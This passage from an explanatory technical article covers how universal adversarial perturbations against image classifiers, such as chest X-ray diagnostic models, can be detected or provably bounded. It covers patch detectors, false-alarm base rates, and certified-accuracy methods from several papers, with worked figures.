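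Universal patterns may also be harder for this kind of detector to catch. If the detector relies on adversarial predictions being fragile, a pattern that works on thousands of different images could produce predictions that look more like normal, stable ones. Park and colleagues found that universal patterns kept some of their effect when shifted, while image-specific ones lost theirs.

Detectors exist for visible universal patches. *SpaNN* (2025) reports good detection of a targeted universal patch of 50 by 50 pixels, pasted once or several times into ordinary photographs. This result may not carry over to a faint pattern spread over a whole X-ray.

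A detection rate also needs a baseline, the rate of false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of altered images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one image in 1,000 has been altered, staff would see about 53 false alarms for every attack caught, and would probably soon stop checking the alerts.

### Certified bounds

All the results so far depend on which attacks researchers tried. Certification instead proves an upper limit on the success rate of any pattern within the budget. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first such method for universal patterns.

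Earlier methods certified each image separately, which is valid for universal patterns but too pessimistic. Suppose one image gets a wrong label only if the attacker brightens it by more than 2 levels, and another only if the attacker darkens it by more than 2. With a budget of 3 levels, an attacker could fool the classifier on either image, so separate checks certify neither. But a single pattern can't both brighten and darken the same pixel, so it can fool the classifier on at most one of the two images.

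To use this, Zeng and colleagues first compute a guaranteed lower limit on each image's margin, the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. For image i, the limit has the form

margin of image i ≥ aᵢ·v + bᵢ,

with one such limit for each rival class. An optimisation program then looks for the single v that makes these limits fall to zero or below for as many images as possible. The images that remain give a certified accuracy A, which no universal pattern within the budget can push lower.

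A certified accuracy of A also limits targeted attacks. If a share p of the images belongs to the target class, the success rate can't exceed p + (1 − A), because any image from another class that is labelled as the target is misclassified. For a set of X-rays in which half show pneumonia, a certified accuracy of 95% means that no pattern within the certified size could make the classifier label more than 55% of the images as pneumonia.

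The guarantee covers only the images used to compute it. To extend it to new images from the same source, Zeng and colleagues subtract an allowance that shrinks as the number of images grows. At 95% confidence, their formula gives an allowance of about 13 percentage points for 100 images and 4 points for 1,000.

Networks trained in the usual ways get very weak certificates. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) certified CIFAR-10 networks on sets of five images, with perturbations limited to 8 levels. Networks trained with the method of Shafahi and colleagues had a certified accuracy of only 0.87%, although their accuracy under actual attacks was above 91%. The true worst-case accuracy lies between these figures, and the gap may come from undiscovered perturbations, loose bounds, or both.

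To make certification easier, Xu and Singh's own training method teaches the network to classify each image correctly within small regions around the perturbations computed for other images in the batch, since a universal pattern has to work on several images at once. Certified accuracy rose to 39.9%, but clean accuracy was only 63.1%, compared with about 94% for the method of Shafahi and colleagues. With a limit of 2 levels, certified accuracy was 67.0% and clean accuracy was 83.5%. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up 10% of the images, a certified accuracy of 39.9% guarantees only that a targeted success rate can't exceed about 70%.

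Newer verifiers tighten the bounds by splitting a problem into simpler cases, such as whether a neuron is active or inactive. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit an earlier system, RABBit, with applying this to universal perturbations, but still describe verification across several inputs as "much underexplored". Their own experiments tested a related property, using aircraft collision-avoidance networks and small pictures of digits, objects and traffic signs. Neither they nor the other two teams certified a diagnostic classifier. A 299 by 299 pixel X-ray has 29 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, and the networks that classify such X-rays are much larger than those with useful certificates.
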